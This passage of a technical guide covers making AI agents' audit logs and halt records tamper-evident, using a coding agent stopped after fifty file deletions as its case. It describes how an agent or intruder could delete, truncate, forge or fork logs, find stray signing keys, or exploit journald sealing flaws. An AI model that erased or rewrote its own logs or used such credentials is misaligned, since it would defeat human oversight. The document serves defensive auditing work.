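| Separate process, tool side | No | No | Partly: no 51st call reached the tool |
| Kernel | Only if it captures model traffic | No | Yes, if it logs deletions |
| Gateway | No | No | Only for deletions that must pass through it |
| Model provider | Yes | No | No |

Only the harness records the verdict, but readers can check it if outside recorders supply the request and the times of the fifty deletions. Anyone with version 4 of the rule can then work out whether the rule required refusing the next deletion. This check can show that the halt was justified under the rule, but not that the rule caused the halt, because an engineer might have stopped the agent at the same moment.

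To record the cause independently, the company could move the rule from the harness to the gateway or another separate component. That component would then receive the 51st request, refuse it, and log both the request and the refusal. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that Aegis, a firewall of this general kind that checks tool calls before they run, worked with 14 agent frameworks and saved a signed record of each call's arguments and the decision on it. The new component can have faults too, so the harness should also keep its log. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) sensibly requires such a gateway to save the basic facts of a call even when its more elaborate processing fails.

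A halt ordered by a person also needs a second system to record it. If an engineer stops the agent through the harness's interface, only the harness records the order. Zhao recommends recording approvals in a separate authorisation server, and a stop order could go through the same server. Its entry would show which account was used to give the order and when, but not who was using the account.

For the software company, a reasonable minimum is the harness's log, a proxy on the model side and a kernel recorder that logs deletions. This would let the company check its own harness and, based on published figures, would add about a millisecond to each model call and slow the agent's work by a few percent. To convince the customer whose invoice was the 51st file, the company would also need entries from someone it does not control, such as the model provider or the repository's host.

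## Keeping the log and its keys out of the system's reach

An accurate entry is of little use if the agent, or an intruder on its machine, can delete it. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) cites reports suggesting that 72% of incident response specialists have come across tampered logs. It also says that some penetration-testing tools can take over a machine and wipe its logs with a single command.

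The storage options below go roughly from weakest to strongest. An ordinary process is a program without administrator rights, such as a command the agent runs.

| Storage | Can an ordinary process delete or alter entries? | Can the administrator of the agent's machine? | Who else can? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File under the agent's own account | Yes | Yes | The cloud account owner, if the company rents the machine; anyone with physical access |
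| File with an append-only attribute | No, it can only add entries | Yes, after removing the attribute | The same people |
| File under a separate account | No | Yes | The same people |
| Remote log server | No | Only with a login for the server | The server's administrator; anyone with physical access to it |
| Write-once disc | No | No | Anyone who can take or break the disc |
| Object lock in cloud storage | No | Depends on the mode | The cloud account owner, in some cases; the provider |
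| Log server behind a one-way link | No | No | The server's administrator; anyone with physical access to it |
| Dedicated logging device | No | No | Whoever holds the device's management key; anyone with physical access |
| Log signed inside an enclave | Depends on where the log is | Yes, but the change shows | Anyone with physical access to the log |

### On the agent's own machine

On Linux, each file's permissions determine which accounts can read or change it. If the harness writes the log under the same account that runs the agent's commands, the permissions don't protect the log from the agent, because any of those commands can edit it.

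An *append-only attribute* is stricter. Once an administrator sets it, programs can add to the end of the log but cannot change or delete existing entries. An administrator can still remove the attribute, edit the log and restore the attribute within seconds. It is worth using anyway because it takes one command to set and would stop a clean-up agent from deleting the log along with the old test files.

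The recorder can also run under a separate account, so that the agent cannot open the log at all. This works only if the agent cannot gain administrator rights. *Back to the Future*, a post on agent credentials by two staff members at NIST, the US standards agency, describes how people often run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts. Many developers' accounts can run commands as an administrator, and an agent using such an account may be able to do the same.

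### On another machine

Storing the log on a separate server puts the entries beyond the reach of the agent's machine. The server should accept new entries, refuse requests to change old ones, and have its own administrator login. If the same login works on both machines, an intruder who steals it can still alter the log.

Write-once discs and drives protect old entries from anyone without physical access to them, but they are slow. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) reports that transferring one megabyte of log entries took 128 milliseconds with a write-once USB drive and 24 with a write-once memory card, against 4 with an ordinary solid-state drive. Someone also has to replace the device when it is full. And a remote administrator can read the entries only through the machine's operating system, which an intruder may have altered to return something else.

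A one-way network link, or data diode, has hardware that can only transmit at one end and hardware that can only receive at the other. An intruder on the agent's machine cannot log in to a server behind such a link, because the server cannot send anything back. The server also cannot confirm that an entry arrived, so the recorder has to send each entry more than once and number the entries to reveal any loss.

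### Cloud locks and who can override them

Cloud providers offer a software version of write-once storage. The customer stores each log file as an *object* with a retention period, and the provider refuses to delete the object until the period ends.

AWS's documentation, *Locking objects with Object Lock*, describes two modes of locking an object. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can still delete the object or change its retention settings. The request must include an instruction to bypass the lock, but the AWS web console adds that instruction by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a halt record there like any other file. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the object or shorten its retention, not even the root user, who controls the whole account. The only way to delete the object before its retention period ends is to delete the AWS account.

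Other providers treat the account owner differently. Google Cloud's *Bucket Lock* describes a retention policy that a customer can lock permanently. The lock also blocks deletion of the project that contains the data, but the project's owner can remove that block. Google also refuses to destroy the encryption keys it manages for locked objects, because nobody could read an object without its key. According to Azure's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data*, a storage account cannot be deleted if any container in it has a locked retention policy, but an unlocked policy does not protect against deletion.

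A locked record can still be hard to find. AWS locks a single version of an object, so someone can still upload a false record under the same name. The true record survives as an older version, but a reader who asks for the file by name gets the false one. A simple delete request also appears to succeed, but it hides the record behind a "delete marker" and leaves the locked version in place. An investigator should therefore list every version, and the recorder should note the version number of each file it stores.

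After a halt, a company can add a legal hold, which has no end date and so suits an investigation of unknown length. But any user with the right permission can remove a hold, so it should supplement compliance mode rather than replace it.

### The gap before an entry is safe

Outside storage cannot protect a log entry until it arrives. Before then, the entry is in the memory of the agent's machine, where an intruder with administrator rights can change or delete it. This *exposure window* is a particular problem for halt records, because the entries from just before the halt are usually the most important and the last to leave the machine.

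An operating system can generate hundreds of thousands of events a second, so audit systems send log entries in batches, often tens of seconds apart. Sending each entry separately would give an intruder less time to tamper with it before it is sent. Ahmad and colleagues point out that an intruder needs only a few hundred milliseconds to tamper with waiting entries.

Custos, the system Paccagnella and colleagues built in 2020, relies on an *enclave*, a protected area of a processor whose memory even the operating system cannot read. The enclave holds the signing key and a running hash of the log, and updates the hash with each new entry. When another machine requests an audit, the enclave signs the hash and the other machine checks it against the log. Custos handled more than a million events a second and slowed demanding workloads by 2% to 7% compared with unprotected logging. But it reveals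 tampering without preventing it, so the content of a deleted entry is lost unless another machine already has a copy.

Later work exposed a weakness in this approach. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) reports that Paccagnella and others showed an intruder can alter entries while they are still queuing for the logging software. Custos builds on Linux's standard audit software, which has such a queue. Custos also assumes that the signing code does not leak the key, for example through its pattern of memory use. In 2018, an attack called Foreshadow extracted secrets from the type of Intel enclave that Custos uses.

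HardLog, from 2022, stores the log on a separate device. The prototype was a $120 computer with its own disk, connected to the main machine by USB. The device appends new entries and deletes entries only when a remote administrator sends an authenticated command. When a program tries to do something that often precedes an attack, such as starting another program or changing permissions, HardLog makes it wait until the device has received every entry so far. Entries for other events arrive within 15 milliseconds. HardLog slowed eight common programs by 6.3% on average compared with no logging. Its designers did not try to protect against physical attacks.

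HardLog makes certain events wait until their log entries are safe, but file deletion is not on its list. In the deletion case, each of the fifty files could have been gone for up to 15 milliseconds before its entry was safe. The company could add deletions to the list, and each deletion would then take about 6 milliseconds longer if the buffer of waiting entries was full. That would hardly slow an agent limited to 50 deletions in 10 minutes, but it would also delay every other program that deletes files.

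A year later, the HardLog researchers and several colleagues concluded that 15 milliseconds was too long, because even a crude attack could overwrite a chosen address in memory in about 5 milliseconds (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023, *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*). Before allowing an event to happen, their system, OmniLog, copies the event's log entry into memory that the operating system cannot reach, and it writes the entry to disk later. OmniLog logs every request that programs make to the operating system, yet it slowed eight programs by only 3.2% on one type of processor and 3.6% on another. Microsoft's *Hardlog* repository has been read-only since August 2025.

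Zhao and colleagues' logging system, Nitro, needs no special hardware. It computes an authentication code inside the kernel as soon as an event occurs, then immediately overwrites the key. An intruder who takes control a moment later can delete entries but cannot forge codes for the old ones. The researchers also found that under heavy load, with no attacker involved, other logging systems lost between 31% and 98% of entries, while Nitro lost almost none.

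### Where the signing key lives

An agent that can read the log's signing key can forge entries with valid signatures. The coding agent needs a credential for the repository, but its task doesn't require the signing key. The two should be kept in separate stores, and no account the agent can use should have access to both.

Companies often fail to keep keys apart in this way. NIST's staff note that people often leave keys and tokens unencrypted in configuration files and logs. They add that an agent looking for a way to finish its task may find and use forgotten credentials. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved signing material left where agents could read it.

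The safest place for the signing key is a separate machine, or a chip or enclave that signs entries without releasing the key. An intruder who controls the recorder can still request signatures on false entries, but only until the company cuts off access, whereas someone who has copied the key can keep signing anywhere.

A thief who has both the key and write access to the log can also replace an old entry and sign the replacement. The key alone does not let anyone delete a locked object or change a copy that someone else holds. Because a signature does not prove when it was made, a reader can rely on an older entry after a theft only if other evidence, such as the storage provider's record of the upload time, shows that the entry existed before the theft.

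Replacing the key regularly limits the damage if it is stolen. Paccagnella and colleagues explain that if one key covers a batch of entries, an intruder who steals it partway through can forge the entries already in that batch but not those in earlier batches. Nitro changes keys after every entry. Replacement helps only if the company destroys each old private key. The company must also keep the matching public keys for as long as it keeps the records, and store them where the agent cannot write, because anyone who can swap a public key can make forged entries appear valid.

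### What NIST asks for

Control AU-9 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems, covers log protection. According to STIGViewer, a site that reproduces the catalogue, the control applies to log settings and reports as well as the log itself. An agent that switched off logging would therefore violate the control even if it didn't change any log entries.

Seven optional additions make the control stricter. The baseline for high-impact systems includes cryptographic protection and storage on a physically different system from the one under audit, according to Open Security Architecture, another site that reproduces the catalogue. Separate storage is meant to stop an intruder who compromises the system from also compromising its records, according to STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*. Another addition requires "hardware-enforced,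 write-once media". A cloud object lock probably does not meet that wording, since the provider enforces it in software. The compliance firm Cloudaware also lists additions that limit access to a subset of privileged users and require dual authorization, meaning two people must approve an action. Dual authorization is the most useful of these against a dishonest manager, because it stops the manager from deleting a halt record alone.

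NIST has not yet set requirements for agents' logs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, asks the public how to make the logs that agents keep of their actions and intentions "tamper-proof and verifiable", and how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The wording implies that the agent writes its own log, which is the weaker arrangement. The project has since published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, according to its NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence).

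### A choice for the deletion case

The software company does not need special hardware for most of its log. The evidence for the halt on 18 November came to 188 entries in under nine minutes, or about one every three seconds. At that rate, the harness's recorder can send each entry to outside storage and wait for confirmation without noticeably slowing the agent. The proxy that logs the model's traffic can do the same. The kernel recorder produces far more entries and would have to send them in batches, perhaps once a second. An agent that gained administrator rights could erase up to a second of unsent kernel entries, but not the copies of its requests that the proxy had already sent.

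A reasonable place to store the log is a locked bucket in compliance mode, in a cloud account the engineering team does not control. The recorders should have permission to add files but not to delete them. A small service in the same account should sign each entry as it arrives, using a key the service cannot export, so that neither the agent nor its machine ever holds the key.

In compliance mode, the company cannot delete a record until its retention period ends, even if a recorder accidentally logged a password or a customer's medical file. AWS suggests testing retention settings in governance mode first, and the company should do that with invented data before it locks anything. The recorders should also encrypt sensitive details, such as the customer's surname in the path of the 51st file, before uploading them.

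The owner of the separate account could still close it and destroy the log. Giving that account to someone outside the engineering team, such as the head of finance, may be enough for the company's own investigations. The customer whose invoice was at risk would need a copy in an account outside the company.

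## Making later changes show with hash chains and changing keys

Locked storage protects an entry only after it arrives, and an investigator often works from a copy that other people have handled. Hash chains and changing keys help the investigator check whether anyone altered the entries before they reached the store or after they left it.

### A chain of five entries

Suppose the log of the halt on 18 November had only five entries. Beside each one, the recorder stores a hash that also covers the previous hash:

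| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | The agent completes its 49th deletion | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ e₁) |
| e₂ | The agent completes its 50th deletion | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂) |
| e₃ | The agent requests a 51st deletion | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃) |
| e₄ | The harness refuses the request under "Deletion rate", version 4 | h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄) |
| e₅ | The harness halts the agent | h₅ = H(h₄ ‖ e₅) |

Each hash in the chain is hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The starting value h₀ can be anything fixed and public, such as a row of zeros. The hash h₅ therefore depends on the first five entries and their order.

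To verify the chain, an investigator joins h₀ to e₁, computes the hash and compares it with the stored h₁. They then do the same with the stored h₁ and e₂, and so on to the end. Any of these changes would cause a mismatch:

| Change | Check that fails |
|---|---|
| Editing e₃ to name a different file | H(h₂ ‖ edited e₃) does not equal h₃ |
| Deleting e₃ and its hash | H(h₂ ‖ e₄) does not equal h₄ |
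| Swapping e₃ and e₄, with their hashes | H(h₂ ‖ e₄) does not equal h₄ |

Someone who edits e₃ could also replace h₃, but then the check on e₄ would fail, because the recorder computed h₄ from the original h₃. They would have to replace every hash from h₃ to the end of the file. Anyone who can write to the whole file can do this, because the chain contains no secret. Once they have recomputed h₃, h₄ and h₅, the chain passes every check, and the investigator would notice the edit only if they had a copy of the original h₅ from somewhere else.

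The chain also can't reveal that entries are missing from the end. If someone deletes e₄ and e₅ with their hashes, the three remaining entries form a valid chain, because they are what the file contained before the recorder wrote the fourth. The shortened log would show the agent requesting a 51st deletion but not the harness refusing it. This attack, called *truncation*, is a serious problem for halt records because the halt comes at the end of the log. Anyone who holds a later entry can detect the gap, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, but an investigator who has only the file can't.

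### Changing the key after every entry

Cryptographers addressed the first weakness in the late 1990s. In 1997, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed that a recorder authenticate its entries with a secret key that changes over time. A year later, Schneier and Kelsey combined changing keys with a hash chain in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. They published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999.

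Before the log begins, the recorder shares a first key, K₁, with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, the recorder then takes four steps:

1. It computes the chain hash hᵢ as before.
2. It computes a message authentication code, tᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, hᵢ), and stores this tag with the entry.
3. It computes the next key, Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ).
4. It erases Kᵢ.

The trusted machine still has K₁, so it can work out every later key and check every tag. (In the full design, the recorder also encrypts each entry under a key derived from Kᵢ, so an intruder can't read old entries either.)

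Suppose an intruder takes over the recorder just after it has written e₅ and changed its key. The only key on the machine is K₆. To change e₃ without detection, the intruder would need to make a new tag under K₃. But K₆ is H(H(H(K₃))), and nobody can feasibly reverse the hash function to recover K₃. This property, called *forward integrity*, means that someone who takes over the recorder cannot change earlier entries without detection. The exception is the latest entry, which has no protection if the intruder arrives before the recorder has replaced the key used for it.

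The guarantee stops at the takeover. If the intruder arrives after e₃ instead, they find K₄ and can write a false e₄ saying that the agent finished its task normally. The false entry gets a valid tag, as does every one after it. Schneier and Kelsey state plainly that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker has gained control. An investigator therefore has to establish when the takeover happened, preferably from evidence outside the log, and treat later entries as the intruder's word. (A recorder that was already writing false entries before any takeover gives them valid tags too.)

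Changing keys also doesn't protect the log from anyone who kept K₁. If the software company generates that key and saves a copy, it can rewrite the whole log and recompute all the tags. The scheme can therefore help the company detect an intruder, but the customer whose invoice was the 51st file can't rely on it to detect changes made by the company.

Verifiers need to check every tag. To save bandwidth, Schneier and Kelsey let a verifier check the hash chain and then send only the last hash and its tag to the trusted machine. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, describe how an intruder could exploit this shortcut. With K₆ in hand, the intruder edits e₃, recomputes the hashes from h₃ onward, and adds a sixth entry with a valid tag. The verifier accepts the log because the chain is consistent and the last tag is valid. Only the old tags on e₃, e₄ and e₅, which the verifier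 never checked, would reveal the change.

### One tag for the whole log

Keys that change do not fully solve truncation. If the intruder deletes e₅ and its tag, the first four entries and their tags are still valid. The intruder cannot continue the log from there, because a new fifth entry would need K₅, which the recorder has erased. But they can leave the log shortened, so it appears to have stopped after e₄.

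Schneier and Kelsey use a closing entry to help detect shortened logs. When the recorder finishes a log, it writes a final entry with the time and then erases its last key. An intruder can't forge a closing entry at an earlier point, so a shortened log will always lack a valid one. But a log may also lack one because it is still in use or because the machine crashed.

Ma and Tsudik's solution is to stop storing a separate tag for each entry. Their recorder keeps one running tag and updates it each time:

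Rᵢ = H(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ MAC(Kᵢ, eᵢ))

It then erases the previous running tag, the entry's own code and the old key. An intruder who arrives after e₅ finds the five entries and R₅. To pass off the first four as the whole log, they would need R₄, which no longer exists and can't be recomputed without the old keys. The trusted machine can therefore detect truncation even in a log with no closing entry.

If a disk error damages one character of e₁, the single final tag no longer matches, but investigators cannot tell from the mismatch which of the five entries is wrong. Storing some intermediate tags would narrow the search, but it would also give the intruder the R₄ they need. Zhao and colleagues solve this in Nitro by encrypting the intermediate tags they store. Operators who use running tags should also be careful with backups, since an old one may contain an unencrypted R₄.

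All these schemes use message authentication codes, so whoever can check the log can also forge it. In *Logcrypt* (2005), Holt and Seamons used public-key cryptography to let people check the log without being able to forge it. Ma and Tsudik also describe a public version of their scheme, in which signatures replace the codes and the recorder combines each new signature with the earlier ones into a single *aggregate signature*. The private key changes after every entry, but one public key, which a certification authority registers at the start, is enough to check the whole log.

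Signatures take more computing time than authentication codes. On a laptop with a 1.73 GHz processor, Ma and Tsudik's fastest version needed 5.6 milliseconds to sign an entry and change the key, and the slowest needed 30 milliseconds. Verifying 10,000 entries took between 21 seconds and five and a half minutes. The harness in the deletion case writes about one entry every three seconds, so even the slowest version would be fast enough. A kernel recorder that logs thousands of events a second would need authentication codes instead.

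### Forward Secure Sealing in Linux

Many companies already have a version of this protection on their machines. Almost all modern Linux distributions include journald, systemd's logging program. Since 2012 it has offered Forward Secure Sealing, which an administrator switches on by generating a pair of keys. The sealing key stays on the machine, and the administrator stores the verification key elsewhere.

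Journald changes the sealing key at fixed intervals, every 15 minutes by default. At the end of an interval that contains entries, it computes an authentication code over them, called a seal, and then replaces the key. *Practical Secure Logging* (Marson and Poettering, 2013) describes the key generator that journald uses, which lets a verifier jump directly to the key for any interval. A verifier checking only last week's entries therefore doesn't have to compute every earlier key, of which there are about 35,000 per year at the default setting.

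The 15-minute interval between key changes is a weakness for halt records. The coding agent made its fifty deletions and its refused request between 14:02:10 and 14:10:52. If journald changed its key at 14:00 and was next due to change it at 14:15, all of these events happened within one interval. An agent that gained administrator rights at 14:12 could rewrite the entries for all of them, and the log would still pass verification. The designers accepted this risk, but a company that relies on the seals should set a much shorter interval.

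Journald also had three flaws that went unreported for about a decade. Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, found that the underlying cryptography was sound but the verification program skipped several necessary checks.

The most serious flaw made the seals worthless against a competent intruder. The program checked that nobody had used an old key to seal newer entries, but not that nobody had used a newer key to seal older ones. An intruder could take the current key from the machine, rewrite entries from last month and seal them again with that key, and the program would report no problem. The researchers wrote software that carried out this attack.

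Another flaw was that journald changed the key but wrote no seal when an interval passed without entries. An intruder could therefore truncate the log by deleting whole intervals from the end, then resume logging, and the gap would look like a period with no entries.

The remaining flaw was that the seals do not cover the indexes journald uses to find entries quickly. An intruder could alter an index to hide entries from filtered views. An investigator who asked for only the coding agent's entries might not see the refusal, although it was still in the file with a valid seal.

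Version 255 of systemd, released in December 2023, fixed the first flaw and most of the second. The verification program now rejects old entries with newer seals, and journald accounts for every interval, including empty ones. The developers adopted a weaker truncation fix than the researchers had proposed, so if journald stopped and restarted during the last full interval before a break-in, the intruder can still remove the entries written after it stopped. The researchers also supplied a patch for the index flaw, but version 255 did not include it. Investigators should therefore compare any filtered view with the full log.

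*CVE-2023-31437*, the US National Vulnerability Database's page on the index flaw, marks the finding as disputed and quotes a reported reply in which the developers denied that any of the three flaws was a vulnerability. SUSE, which sells a version of Linux, rates the severity of the truncation flaw at 2.3 out of 10, while the database rates it at 5.3. SUSE's score is lower partly because it assumes that the attacker already has high privileges on the machine. That is a normal way to score a software flaw, but it is a poor guide to the value of a sealed log as evidence, because sealing is meant to withstand exactly that kind of attacker.

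### What sealing every entry costs

A recorder that immediately seals each entry avoids journald's 15-minute gap, but it has to work very quickly on a busy machine. KennyLoggings, which Paccagnella and others built in 2020, computes a code for each entry inside the kernel and then replaces the key with its hash. Hoang, Wu and Yuan report in *Faster Yet Safer* that KennyLoggings slowed programs that generate many log entries by 8% to 11%. It also slowed individual requests to the operating system by 40% to 53% on a machine running many threads. To save time, it prepares 200,000 keys in advance, which leaves 3.2 megabytes of secret keys in memory for an attacker to spy on.

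Hoang and colleagues' own system, QuickLog2, holds 48 bytes of secrets and keeps one running tag for the whole log. It seals a 256-byte entry in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings. At that speed, the cryptography would seem to add almost no delay.

Zhao and colleagues found otherwise when they tested QuickLog2 under heavy loads. Logging added between 16% and 895% to the processor time a program needed without it. At the upper end, a task that normally took one minute of processor time took almost ten.

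Nitro did 10 to 25 times better than existing systems on seven demanding workloads and 2 to 10 times better on ordinary programs. The researchers chose settings that kept its average overhead on the demanding workloads below 32%. Nitro used about as much processor time as eAudit, a fast logger with no cryptographic protection, and sometimes less.

Most of the improvement came from how Nitro handles entries rather than from faster cryptography. When the researchers added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit without changing the rest of its design, the combination lost between 10% and 52% of its entries under the heaviest load, while Nitro never lost more than about 2%. With a single key, processor cores must take turns sealing entries. Nitro gives each core its own key and tag, which came to 1.2 kilobytes of secrets on a 36-core machine. It also moves entries to disk less often.

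The researchers also offer a faster version, Nitro-R, which discards repeated events before sealing them. If the same process makes the same request twice within a second, only the first appears in the log. This would be a bad choice for the deletion case. If the coding agent tried to delete a file, failed and immediately tried again, the log would show only one attempt, and an investigator could not tell whether the harness had wrongly counted the retry towards the limit of 50. Zhao and colleagues recommend the ordinary version where the integrity of the log matters most.

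This overhead matters for the kernel recorder but not much for the harness's log. The figures suggest that a company should test the recorder during the machine's busiest hour. If the recorder drops an entry before sealing it, the hash chain will have no broken link to show the loss.

### How chains fail in practice

An unaltered log can fail verification if two programs write the same entry differently. Many logs use JSON, a text format in which the order of fields usually has no meaning. One program may put the rule's limit before its time window and another may put it after, or write 50 as 50.0. The meaning is the same but the hash is different, so the entry looks to an investigator as if someone tampered with it. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a strict form of CBOR, a binary format, that allows only one order of fields and one way to write each number. A simpler precaution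 is to store the exact bytes that the recorder hashed and verify those.

Two processes that write to the same chain can also break it. If the main agent's recorder and the child agent's recorder both read h₃ at the same moment and each adds an entry, both entries will follow h₃, and whichever comes second in the file will fail the check. Bindschaedler and colleagues send all entries through a single writer, which numbers them in the order they arrive. Because that order may not match the order in which the agent acted, an entry can also carry a label showing which actions ran at the same time.

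The alternative is to give each recorder its own chain, as Nitro does for each processor core. This suits the software company, whose harness, proxy and kernel recorder are already separate programs. Each chain protects the order of its own entries, but an investigator has to use times or request numbers to line up entries from different chains.

Old keys may survive in places the recorder can't reach. Schneier and Kelsey assume that the recorder can erase a key beyond recovery, but Dörre and Ottenhues point out that this is hard to guarantee. The operating system may have copied the key to disk when memory ran short, or an administrator may have saved a snapshot of the whole machine. If a snapshot from 14:02 contains the key then in use, anyone who finds it can compute every later key and rewrite the record of all fifty deletions. The company should keep the sealing key out of snapshots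 and backups.

Restoring a snapshot causes a different problem, because the recorder then reuses keys. This may produce two different versions of e₃, both with valid tags. The company should start a new log with a new key whenever it restores a machine.

Journald's keys depend on the clock, so a wrong clock can also cause trouble. If the clock jumps forward, journald moves on to the right key. But if a machine starts up with its clock ahead and then corrects it, journald may already have destroyed the key for the correct time. In a 2021 message to systemd's mailing list, *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization*, Lennart Poettering suggests waiting until the machine has the correct time before journald starts writing its log to disk.

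A hash chain reveals changes only when someone checks it. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs* describes a service that verifies the project's journald-sealed log every hour and each time the machine starts. Regular checks are useful even before any tampering, because they help date a later break-in and reveal faults such as mismatched formats before an investigation depends on the log.

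The check should run on a different machine from the recorder, because an intruder who controls the agent's machine could make a local check report success. They might also find the verification key there, and journald's verification key can regenerate every sealing key since the log began. In the deletion case, the separate cloud account that stores the log is a good place to keep the key and run the check. The company should run the check at least daily, and again after any halt, before an engineer restarts the agent.

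## Giving outsiders checkpoints they can compare

A company can *fork* a log by giving two readers different versions that both pass every check. Suppose the software company wants its regulator to believe that a person was supervising the coding agent. It copies the log of 18 November up to the request for a 51st deletion and writes a new ending, in which an engineer notices the request and halts the agent. The regulator gets this version, and the customer gets the original, in which the deletion rule halted the agent. Both versions have unbroken hash chains and valid signatures because the company holds the keys, so neither reader can detect the fork from their own copy.

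Two readers could detect that the company had shown them different versions of the log by comparing checkpoints. A checkpoint gives the length of the log and one hash that covers every entry, and the company signs it. The readers' checkpoints may cover different lengths of the log, but a structure called a Merkle tree makes it possible to compare them. If the readers never meet, outside parties called witnesses can compare checkpoints for them.

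### A tree over eight entries

Suppose the log has eight entries. The first five are the same as before: the 49th deletion, the 50th, the request for a 51st, the refusal and the halt. Entries e₆, e₇ and e₈ record when the main process stopped, when the child agent stopped and when the credential stopped working. A Merkle tree hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the *root*, is left:

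```
                      T(1–8)
              /                  \
         T(1–4)                  T(5–8)
        /      \                /      \
   T(1–2)      T(3–4)      T(5–6)      T(7–8)
   /    \      /    \      /    \      /    \
 T(1)  T(2)  T(3)  T(4)  T(5)  T(6)  T(7)  T(8)
```

Each entry's hash is T(i) = H(0 ‖ eᵢ), and each hash above that level is H(1 ‖ left ‖ right). The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

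Suppose the customer has a checkpoint containing the root and wants to confirm that the refusal, e₄, is in the log. The company sends e₄ and three hashes: T(3), T(1–2) and T(5–8). The customer then computes:

1. T(4) = H(0 ‖ e₄)
2. T(3–4) = H(1 ‖ T(3) ‖ T(4))
3. T(1–4) = H(1 ‖ T(1–2) ‖ T(3–4))
4. T(1–8) = H(1 ‖ T(1–4) ‖ T(5–8))

If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, e₄ was in the log when the company signed. This is an *inclusion proof*. The customer doesn't see the other seven entries, whereas with a hash chain the company would have to hand over every entry after e₄.

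A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log extends a shorter one without changing it. Suppose the regulator has a checkpoint from when the log had five entries, with the root H(1 ‖ T(1–4) ‖ T(5)). The company now sends T(1–4), T(5), T(6) and T(7–8). The regulator uses the first two hashes to recompute the old root and all four to compute the new one. If both roots match their checkpoints, the first five entries are the same in both logs. If the company had changed e₄ between the two checkpoints, T(1–4) would be different, and the company could not find four hashes that produce both roots.

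Inclusion and consistency proofs stay small because doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. A million entries need 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. An inclusion proof then contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. A consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes.

### From website certificates to private logs

In 2009, the computer scientists Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach proposed a tree-based log that could produce both kinds of proof. The idea came into wide use because of false website certificates. A browser accepts a website as genuine if a certificate authority has vouched for it. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates. In response, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published in 2013 as RFC 6962. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs,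 so website owners can look for certificates they never requested.

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) revised the design in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162). They describe their tree as essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's except in how it handles incomplete trees. They acknowledge that a dishonest log could show different versions to different people, so their design treats each log as a trusted third party and leaves a remedy to other work.

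Public logs also close. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* describes in the past tense the logs that Let's Encrypt built to the 2013 standard, and links to a plan for ending them. A company that relies on such a log should store each inclusion proof and checkpoint with the halt record rather than expect to fetch them years later.

Publishing every entry is acceptable for certificates, which are public anyway, but not for a log with customers' names in its file paths. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an early IETF draft, proposes that a company keep its entries private and send out only checkpoints. Anyone who receives a checkpoint learns how long the log is and how often the company signs it, but nothing about the entries.

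### What a witness checks

A *witness* is an outside party that countersigns a checkpoint if it extends the last one the witness accepted from the same log. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification for this exchange, has the company send the new checkpoint, the length of the log at the previous one and a consistency proof between the two. The witness then checks that:

- it knows the log, and the signature matches a key it trusts for that log
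- the previous length matches the witness's own record
- the consistency proof is valid
- the root is unchanged, if the length is unchanged

If any check fails, the witness refuses to sign. Otherwise it saves the new checkpoint and returns a countersignature with the time. It has to compare and save in one indivisible step, because two requests arriving together could otherwise leave the shorter log as its latest record. The company could then extend that log with different entries.

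Suppose a witness countersigned the true log when it had five entries. The company can't later get the same witness to countersign the version with the engineer, because no valid consistency proof connects the two. The failed attempt may also be evidence, and the protocol allows the witness to record it.

The witness never sees the entries, so it can't tell whether they are true. As Mih points out, it also can't tell whether the company keeps a second log under another name. The company should tell the customer and the regulator the log's name, its public key and its witnesses before the agent starts work. Otherwise the company could show each of them a different, properly witnessed log.

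### Dishonest and missing witnesses

A witness that colludes with the company can countersign both versions of the log. The usual defence is to require signatures from N of M witnesses. Any two groups of N witnesses share at least 2N − M members, so a fork can succeed only if at least that many witnesses sign both versions.

If a checkpoint needs signatures from three of five witnesses, the groups that sign two conflicting versions may have only one witness in common, so one dishonest witness is enough for the company to get both signed. If it needs four signatures, three witnesses would have to cheat, but the company can get enough signatures only if no more than one witness is offline, rather than two. Both calculations assume that every reader relies on the same five witnesses. If the customer and the regulator trust entirely different ones, the company can show each a different version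 without any witness cheating.

According to *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, signatures from even several honest witnesses show only that they saw a statement and did not immediately find an error in it. But the statement can no longer stay secret, which makes fraud riskier.

If too many witnesses are offline, the log can continue, but new entries have no outside protection until the witnesses return, and Mih forbids companies from claiming otherwise. A witness that the company runs itself does not count. The draft also requires each company that publishes checkpoints to declare the longest time it will leave between them, so that outsiders can notice when one is missing.

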